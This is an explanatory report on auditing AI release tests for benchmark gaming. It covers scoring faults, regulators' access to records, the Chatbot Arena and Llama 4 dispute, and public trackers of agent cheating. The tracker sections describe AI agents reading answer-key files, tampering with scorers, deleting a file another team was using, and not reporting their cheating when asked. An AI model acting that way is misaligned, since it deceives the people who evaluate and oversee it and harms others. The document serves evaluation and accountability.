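| Edits never reach the scorer | On two benchmarks, every edit to the labels of the answer options got lost before scoring, so the models seemed unaffected by it |
| Software can't read the answers | It read only 44% of one model's answers to a truthfulness test and counted the rest as wrong |
| Scoring doesn't follow the benchmark's rules | A score of 99% looked like excellent fairness but meant that the model nearly always preferred the stereotype |
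| Error margins ignore pairing | An earlier version treated each question and its edited copy as unrelated, which distorted the margins |
| One measure for tests with opposite aims | A model never changed its answer when the people's demographic group changed, which could mean a fair model or a broken test |

They introduced one of the scoring faults themselves while repairing something else. Their new scorer looked for two possible answers among a model's 50 most likely next tokens. On most questions neither answer was among them, so the scorer used a default, and the harmless edits appeared to have exactly zero effect. They noticed only because they looked at the raw output after the repair.

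To catch such faults, Li and colleagues propose six checks:

1. Fewer than 20% of the edits leave the text that the scorer reads unchanged, and the software can read at least 95% of the answers.
2. The model's score on the unedited questions beats guessing by at least two standard errors.
3. The harmless edits move the score by at least 0.02 before anyone uses that movement as the bottom of a ratio.
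4. The error margins keep each question paired with its edited copies.
5. The report states whether a good model should change its answer after each kind of edit.
6. After every repair, someone inspects the raw output and adds an automatic test that would have caught the bug.

They then sorted their ten combinations of model and benchmark. Three were ineligible because the edits or the measure did not suit the benchmark, three used an unvalidated scorer, two failed a numerical check, and two were promising but exploratory. None could be confirmed because the last two checks were still proposals, so the lack of confirmed combinations is not evidence against the benchmarks.

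The checks are a good minimum, but some of the limits are too loose for a release gate. An audit of 400 scenarios could pass the first check even if as many as 79 edits had no effect, while the result of the invented gate depends on only four items. The ratio also measures only the size of a change, so a model that switches from a right answer to a wrong one looks just as responsive as a model that does the reverse, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. An auditor of the gate should therefore count correct answers after each requirement edit. This evidence comes from one case study with 200 questions per benchmark, and nobody yet knows how common these faults are elsewhere.

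### Who can demand the records

The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Article 55 of its AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. Li and colleagues note that the article calls for documented evidence but doesn't prescribe a benchmark. Under Articles 91 and 92, the European Commission can demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request technical access to the model, including its source code. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026. The Commission could use them to ask for old test versions and item-level results, but private researchers have no such right.

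The United States has relied more on the companies. On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord with President Trump, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary. An external auditor could do no more than confirm that a company followed its own procedures, and a company can follow them while using an easier grader.

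Earlier that month, Anthropic had committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Such embedded evaluators could in principle see everything listed in the access table.

Anthropic has also given an outside group, METR, unusually deep access. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on training and computing power, results for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, whose statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writes that this work began well before the pledge and is separate from it. METR's work therefore can't count as evidence that the company has kept the pledge.

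| Arrangement | Binding? | Test versions and item-level results? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | The Commission can request them; the public can't |
| White House accord | No | An external auditor, with no assurance of either |
| Embedded evaluators | Company pledges | Possible, depending on the terms |
| METR's review at Anthropic | By agreement | Benchmark scores and other internal data for METR; a redacted report for the public |

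### Independence and the case for secrecy

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The public can't check much of the reasoning because, as METR discloses, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative.

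The agreement allowed them to disclose this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Disclosing redactions is better than leaving them unmarked, although, as Infobae reports, the public still has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

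METR has also disagreed publicly with its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An auditor that can publish such a finding has some independence. Anthropic still invited METR in and controlled what the public saw, at a time when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's earlier post on GPT-5.6 Sol, so neither company has given up control over publication.

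Developers have serious reasons for confidentiality. McCandlish argues that explaining exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research would be commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up theirs, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. For release tests, disclosure could also expose the test items.

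These arguments against publication are much weaker against showing the material to an auditor who has agreed to keep it secret. They also apply to less of a release test than a developer might suggest. A list of 400 item numbers marked pass or fail, the number of candidates, and a hash of the grader would give a competitor very little help in building a model. An auditor can reasonably ask the developer to publish all three and accept secrecy for the scenarios and the training data. The auditor can also settle before starting that the report will identify every conclusion that depends on something the developer withheld.

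## How benchmark gaming is documented and a finding written up

The best-documented dispute over selectively reported scores concerns Chatbot Arena and the Llama 4 models that Meta released in April 2025. The Arena is a public ranking based on users' votes, and no developer has to hold back a model that does badly on it. But its critics, like an auditor of a release test, had to work out from partial records how many models a developer had tried and which result it had published.

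### Counting the private models

A visitor to the Arena types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns these battles into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which model i beats model j with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ)),

where β is a model's strength. The site rescales the strengths so that a model with a lead of 100 points should win about 64% of its battles.

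Developers can also test unreleased models there under code names. To count these models for *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) used software that collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the models "Who are you?" They found 27 code-named models that appeared to be Meta's and ten that appeared to be Google's. Meta had another 16 on a separate ranking for models that can read images.

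A model's own answer is imperfect evidence of who made it. Some models built by the Arena's staff named OpenAI or Google as their maker, and anyone can adapt Llama's public weights into a model that still identifies itself as Llama. The evidence was also much stronger for some models than for others. One called "kronus" named Meta as its maker 73 times, while seven called "unicorn-engine" did so only 18 times in total. Without those seven, the count would still be 20 instead of 27, and the platform did not dispute the higher figure in its published reply.

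Singh and colleagues never saw the private models' scores, so they could show that Meta had the opportunity to pick its best result, but not that it did so or how much it gained. They estimated the possible gain using a simulation, their own experiments and a general proof that the best of several noisy scores is too high on average.

For "The Leaderboard Illusion", researchers submitted two identical copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B, to Chatbot Arena under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

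They also trained three versions of another small model. As the share of Arena conversations in the training data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate against the same opposing model rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the site. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Training on Arena conversations therefore improved the model's results on similar prompts but not on the general knowledge test.

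Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes with the companies they criticised. They disclosed this and said Cohere had never submitted private variants before these experiments.

### The platform's objections

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the Arena, welcomed some of the recommendations but disputed several claims. Its strongest objection was to the simulation, which originally suggested that private testing could add more than 100 points. LMArena pointed out that the researchers had drawn scores from bell curves whose arbitrary spread determined the result. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes.

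LMArena's figure is plausible if the variants are equally good. After 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, a score has a standard error of about six points, so the best of 50 identical variants would score about 14 points too high. If the variants differed in quality, the gain would be larger. LMArena considers this a benefit because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

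The paper now gives two figures for the simulated gain, neither of which measures what Meta gained. A summary gives about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20 variants and describes a simulation based on generated battles. The researchers may have redone the simulation without updating the summary.

LMArena also objected that the researchers had left out the confidence intervals for the identical copies' scores, which overlap. The paper now includes them. The 17-point gap is well within what chance would produce, as expected for two copies of the same model. But the overlap doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that can publish the higher of two scores benefits from chance.

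The two sides also disagreed about whether the private testing was secret. LMArena said its policy on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024 and any developer could submit variants. It said it had tested nine for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. The researchers found six Cohere variants in their crawl, so they may have missed some, or LMArena may have counted later ones. But LMArena also promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, which suggests the old policy had not made this clear.

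LMArena disputed the researchers' claim that open models had only 8.8% of the Arena's data, and gave its own figure of 40.9%. The two figures differ mostly because they define "open" differently. The 8.8% figure covers only fully open-source models. With models that have public weights but no fully open licence included, the researchers' own estimates add up to 38.6%.

LMArena said the effect of selection fades as a model collects new votes. It promised that if more than ten models had been in private testing in parallel, it would label a model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 votes cast after its release. A release gate collects no new votes, so the chosen model would need to be run on fresh items instead.

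### Meta's account and LeCun's statement

When Meta released Llama 4, it disclosed that the model with the high Arena score was an experimental version tuned for conversation, different from the one people could download. A reader who saw only the ranking could easily miss this, and Meta did not disclose how many variants it had tried. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led its work on generative AI, denied that the company had trained its models on test sets. The later conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* says, without naming Meta, that "one provider" tested 27 variants before one model appeared publicly in second place.

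Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said in an interview quoted in *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. This is important evidence because he held a senior post at the company. He was describing a different practice from the one Al-Dahle denied, since a team can choose a different model for each benchmark without training any of them on the test.

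Branford and Kraft call this an "admitted manipulation", which is slightly stronger than the quotation supports. LeCun described a practice and its purpose, but in the quoted passage he didn't say who decided on it or whether they meant to mislead the public. Branford and Kraft themselves write that widespread intentional misconduct is hard, if not impossible, to prove.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
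|---|---|---|
| Code-named models that called themselves Meta's | Meta tested many variants privately | Their scores, and how Meta chose among them |
| Identical copies with different scores | Chance can move a model several places | How much Meta gained |
| Proof and simulation | Publishing only the best score inflates it | The size of the effect on the real site |
| Training on Arena conversations | Such data can raise scores on similar prompts | Whether any developer used it this way |
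| Meta's launch statement | The ranked model was not the released one | How many readers understood this |
| LeCun's statement | The team chose models to improve benchmark results | Who decided, and whether they meant to mislead |

### Trackers that measure cheating by models

Two public trackers from late 2026 measure how often AI models cheat on tasks. These rates don't show whether a developer has changed its tests, for example by loosening a grader, but they still matter to an auditor. If a model tends to look for answer keys, its score on a release test may be invalid even if no person interfered.

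*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives AI agents hard assignments along with an opportunity to cheat. In one, an agent has to use visual clues to work out where a photograph was taken, but the image's metadata points to a file containing the coordinates. Trying to read the file counts as cheating, even if the attempt fails, but noticing the pointer does not. The overall cheating rate is the unweighted average across ten categories of such assignments.

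Overall cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. Averaging obscures large differences between categories, as it does in a release suite. Opus 5.5 cheated in 62% of the mathematical research episodes, and that category accounts for more than half of its overall rate. Phan and colleagues also warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they planted.

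The second tracker is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for security and safety. It includes a measure of how often agents cheat on "ordinary tasks", averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times and counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses boundaries. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared build cache deleted a large file that another team was still using.

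| Model | CheatBench | Frontier Hazard Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | at most 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 50.9% |

The Gray Swan figures for Opus, Gemini and Grok come from UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. The limit for GPT-6 Astra comes from a Gray Swan press release (2026), which gives a range of 0.7% to 9.5% for a group of five models.

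Both trackers put Opus 5.5 well ahead of Gemini and Grok, but their results for GPT-6 Astra differ sharply, most likely because they test different situations. CheatBench makes honest work difficult, puts a tempting shortcut within reach and mostly relies on the model to infer that taking it would be wrong. Small changes to such a test can greatly affect how much a model cheats. When Phan and colleagues changed one sentence in a chess task so that the agent had to show its ability against "other players", cheating fell sharply.

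Telling models to do their own work had mixed effects in CheatBench. Such reminders could substantially reduce cheating, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after one of them. Mantas Mazeika, one of the CheatBench researchers, says in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that these instructions can sometimes control the problem.

A third measurement, by the UK AI Security Institute, found lower cheating rates than most of CheatBench's. The institute tested five models on cyberattack tasks with clear rules, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates between 7.8% and 14.1% over 475 runs per model. These were mostly older models, so the difference may come from the models as well as the tests. The institute also found that models did not reliably report their cheating when asked.

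The trackers also differ in whether their test items are public. The Center for AI Safety, where most of the CheatBench researchers work, has released its benchmark publicly, so anyone can inspect it and developers can train on it. Gray Swan keeps its items private, which helps keep developers from training on them, but readers have to trust its judgement of what counts as cheating.

Gray Swan also does private evaluations for AI developers and built 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. It says it pays for its public tests itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. UA.News reports that an Nvidia model came out as the most vulnerable to planted instructions, so the partnership did not prevent an embarrassing result. This is only mildly reassuring, because one bad result can't show that Gray Swan treats every client equally.

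*BAITBENCH* (2026) describes a method closer to an auditor's. Agents work on machine learning tasks with a planted shortcut that works on the public data but not on the held-out data, and researchers judge cheating by the gap between the two scores. An auditor checking a developer similarly compares a model's score on the evaluation that decides release with its score on fresh items.

### What the report should contain

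An audit report should let a hostile reader repeat the reasoning. The table shows a short but complete report for the invented gate on unauthorised actions, in the version of the case where the developer replaced the grader.

| Part | Entry for the invented gate |
|---|---|
| Claim | The new model passes only because the developer changed the grader |
| Versions compared | Old and new model, old and new grader, each with a hash; the same 400 items and harness |
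| Checks planned | Cross-scoring, human marking of disputed answers, person-fit, 400 fresh items |
| Checks run | The first three; the developer refused access for the fresh items |
| Results | Old model: 364 passes under the old grader, 380 under the new. New model: 368 and 384. Raters accepted 5 of the 17 upgraded marks, which leaves 372 passes against a required 380. Person-fit found nothing unusual |
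| Innocent explanations | A proper correction: raters rejected 12 of the 17 upgrades. A real improvement: at most one of the five points under either grader |
| Developer's reply | A contractor changed the grader to reduce false failures, and nobody told the team that wrote the system card |
| Conclusion | Change undisclosed; intent not shown |

The claim should be specific enough that evidence could show it to be false. The claim in the table would be false if the raters had accepted 13 of the upgrades. "The developer gamed its safety tests" is too vague, because people could argue about what "gamed" means. The auditor should also state what they are not claiming. In this case, they have no evidence that anyone fitted the model to the test items, because nobody ran the check that could have shown it.

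The list of checks has to include those that found nothing. If an auditor runs ten independent checks, each with a 10% false-alarm rate, an honest release has a 65% chance of triggering at least one. A report that described only that check would look convincing but provide very little evidence of gaming. The person-fit check found nothing, so its result belongs in the table too. That result does not weaken the finding, because a more lenient grader need not produce a strange pattern of answers.

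For each innocent explanation, the auditor should name a test that could have confirmed it. Writing that a proper correction "seems unlikely" isn't enough. If no test was possible, the explanation can't be ruled out, and this limits how strong the conclusion can be.

The developer should see the draft, data and calculations before publication and have a fixed period to respond, perhaps two weeks. It may correct facts and ask the auditor to remove test items, but it should not be able to veto the conclusion. Singh and colleagues shared their recommendations with the Arena's organisers before publication, but the two sides still argued in public over missing confidence intervals and the meaning of a simulated figure. Exchanging calculations beforehand could have settled both points.

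The auditor should print the reply in full and keep a dated list of later corrections. Otherwise readers may go on quoting a figure that the auditor has withdrawn, or find two different figures in the same document.

### Four grades of conclusion

Auditors need a scale that keeps a strange number separate from an accusation. Four grades are enough:

| Grade | What the auditor has to show | What is not enough |
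|---|---|---|
| Unexplained shift | The gate's result moved by more than chance and the declared changes can explain | One flag from a long list of checks |
| Cause identified | A particular change to the model or test produced the movement | A plausible mechanism, or convenient timing |
| Change undisclosed | The developer's account leaves out or misdescribes that change | Silence about a detail that did not affect the result |
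| Intent shown | Someone knew that the change would move the result without a matching real improvement, and made it for that reason | A motive, a near miss or a failure to disclose |

Finding a cause can clear a developer of benchmark gaming. If the cause is a proper correction, the only remaining question is whether the developer declared it.

Establishing intent nearly always requires internal records. A message in which someone asks for a grader that the model can pass would be strong evidence. So would a log showing that a team tried six graders on the same answers and kept the only one that gave a pass, although the team might still claim that it had picked the most accurate one. If an automated agent made the change, the auditor should report the agent's instructions and who reviewed its work.

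On this scale, different claims about the Llama 4 case get different grades. Meta's own statement establishes that the ranked model was not the released one, and Meta disclosed that difference. It did not disclose the number of private variants, and without their scores nobody can say how much selection affected the ranking. LeCun's remark is evidence that the team chose models to get better results, but it is not enough on its own to show that anyone intended to deceive.

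Secrecy can also be a problem even when there is no evidence that a score changed. Branford and Kraft describe how OpenAI paid for the creation of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and OpenAI and Epoch AI kept this quiet until OpenAI announced its o3 model. The companies had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. That is a good reason to ask for a held-out test, but the case doesn't reach even the lowest grade, because nobody has shown a shift in the score that needs explaining.

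If the checks find nothing, the report should state how large a change they could have detected. "No evidence of retuning" means much more after a test on 2,000 fresh items than after a comparison of two published averages.

### How often a flag is right

Even an accurate check gives mostly false alarms if retuning is rare. If 5% of releases are retuned, and a check flags 90% of those and 10% of the others, about two-thirds of the flagged releases were not retuned. These rates are invented, though person-fit performed about this well against models told to be cautious in one category.

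Among 1,000 releases, 50 are retuned and the check flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 honest ones. Only 45 of the 140 flags are right, or 32%. In general, if b is the share of releases that are retuned, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the chance that a flag is right is

P(retuned | flag) = db / (db + f(1 − b)).

A single flag therefore raises the probability of retuning from 5% to 32%, which justifies asking for records but not accusing anyone. A clean result is more informative, since only five of the 860 releases without a flag, or 0.6%, are retuned.

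Suppose the auditor runs a second check with the same error rates, and its errors are independent of the first check's. Among the releases the first check flagged, the second flags about 40 of the 45 retuned ones and about 10 of the 95 honest ones. A release flagged by both checks then has an 81% chance of being retuned. However, requiring two flags catches only 81% of retuned releases instead of 90%. If the second check does not flag a release that the first one did, the two results cancel out and the probability returns to 5%.

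Nobody knows the real share of retuned releases, and it has a large effect on the answer:

| Share of releases that are retuned (assumed) | Chance that one flag is right | Chance that two independent flags are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 45% |
| 5% | 32% | 81% |
| 20% | 69% | 95% |

An auditor should publish the detection and false-alarm rates and show the result under several assumptions about what share of developers interfere with their tests. Readers who disagree about that share can then draw their own conclusions from the same evidence.

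Two checks on the same data have related errors. A significance test on the gate's total and a test of which items became easier use the same 400 marks, so both may flag an honest model that has a lucky run. Suppose an honest release that triggers the first check has a 50% chance of triggering the second, instead of 10%, and the second check flags 95% of the retuned releases that the first one caught. About 43 retuned and 48 honest releases would then get two flags, and the chance that a release with two flags is retuned would be 47%, not 81%. If the second check merely repeated the first, the chance would stay at 32%.

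Repeating a check on new scenarios removes the effect of luck in the original items, but the second check isn't necessarily independent of the first, because the same faulty grader can distort both sets of results. A legitimate repair aimed at the release gate can also set off several checks at once because, like gaming, it raises one component more than the rest. A better second check uses a different kind of evidence, such as human grading or the developer's record of what it changed.

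To measure how often two checks both raise a false alarm on the same comparison, the auditor can run them on comparisons known to be honest, including models whose developers openly fixed a failing gate. Multiplying two 10% false-alarm rates gives a joint rate of 1%, but confirming a rate that low would take about 300 honest comparisons with no double alarm.
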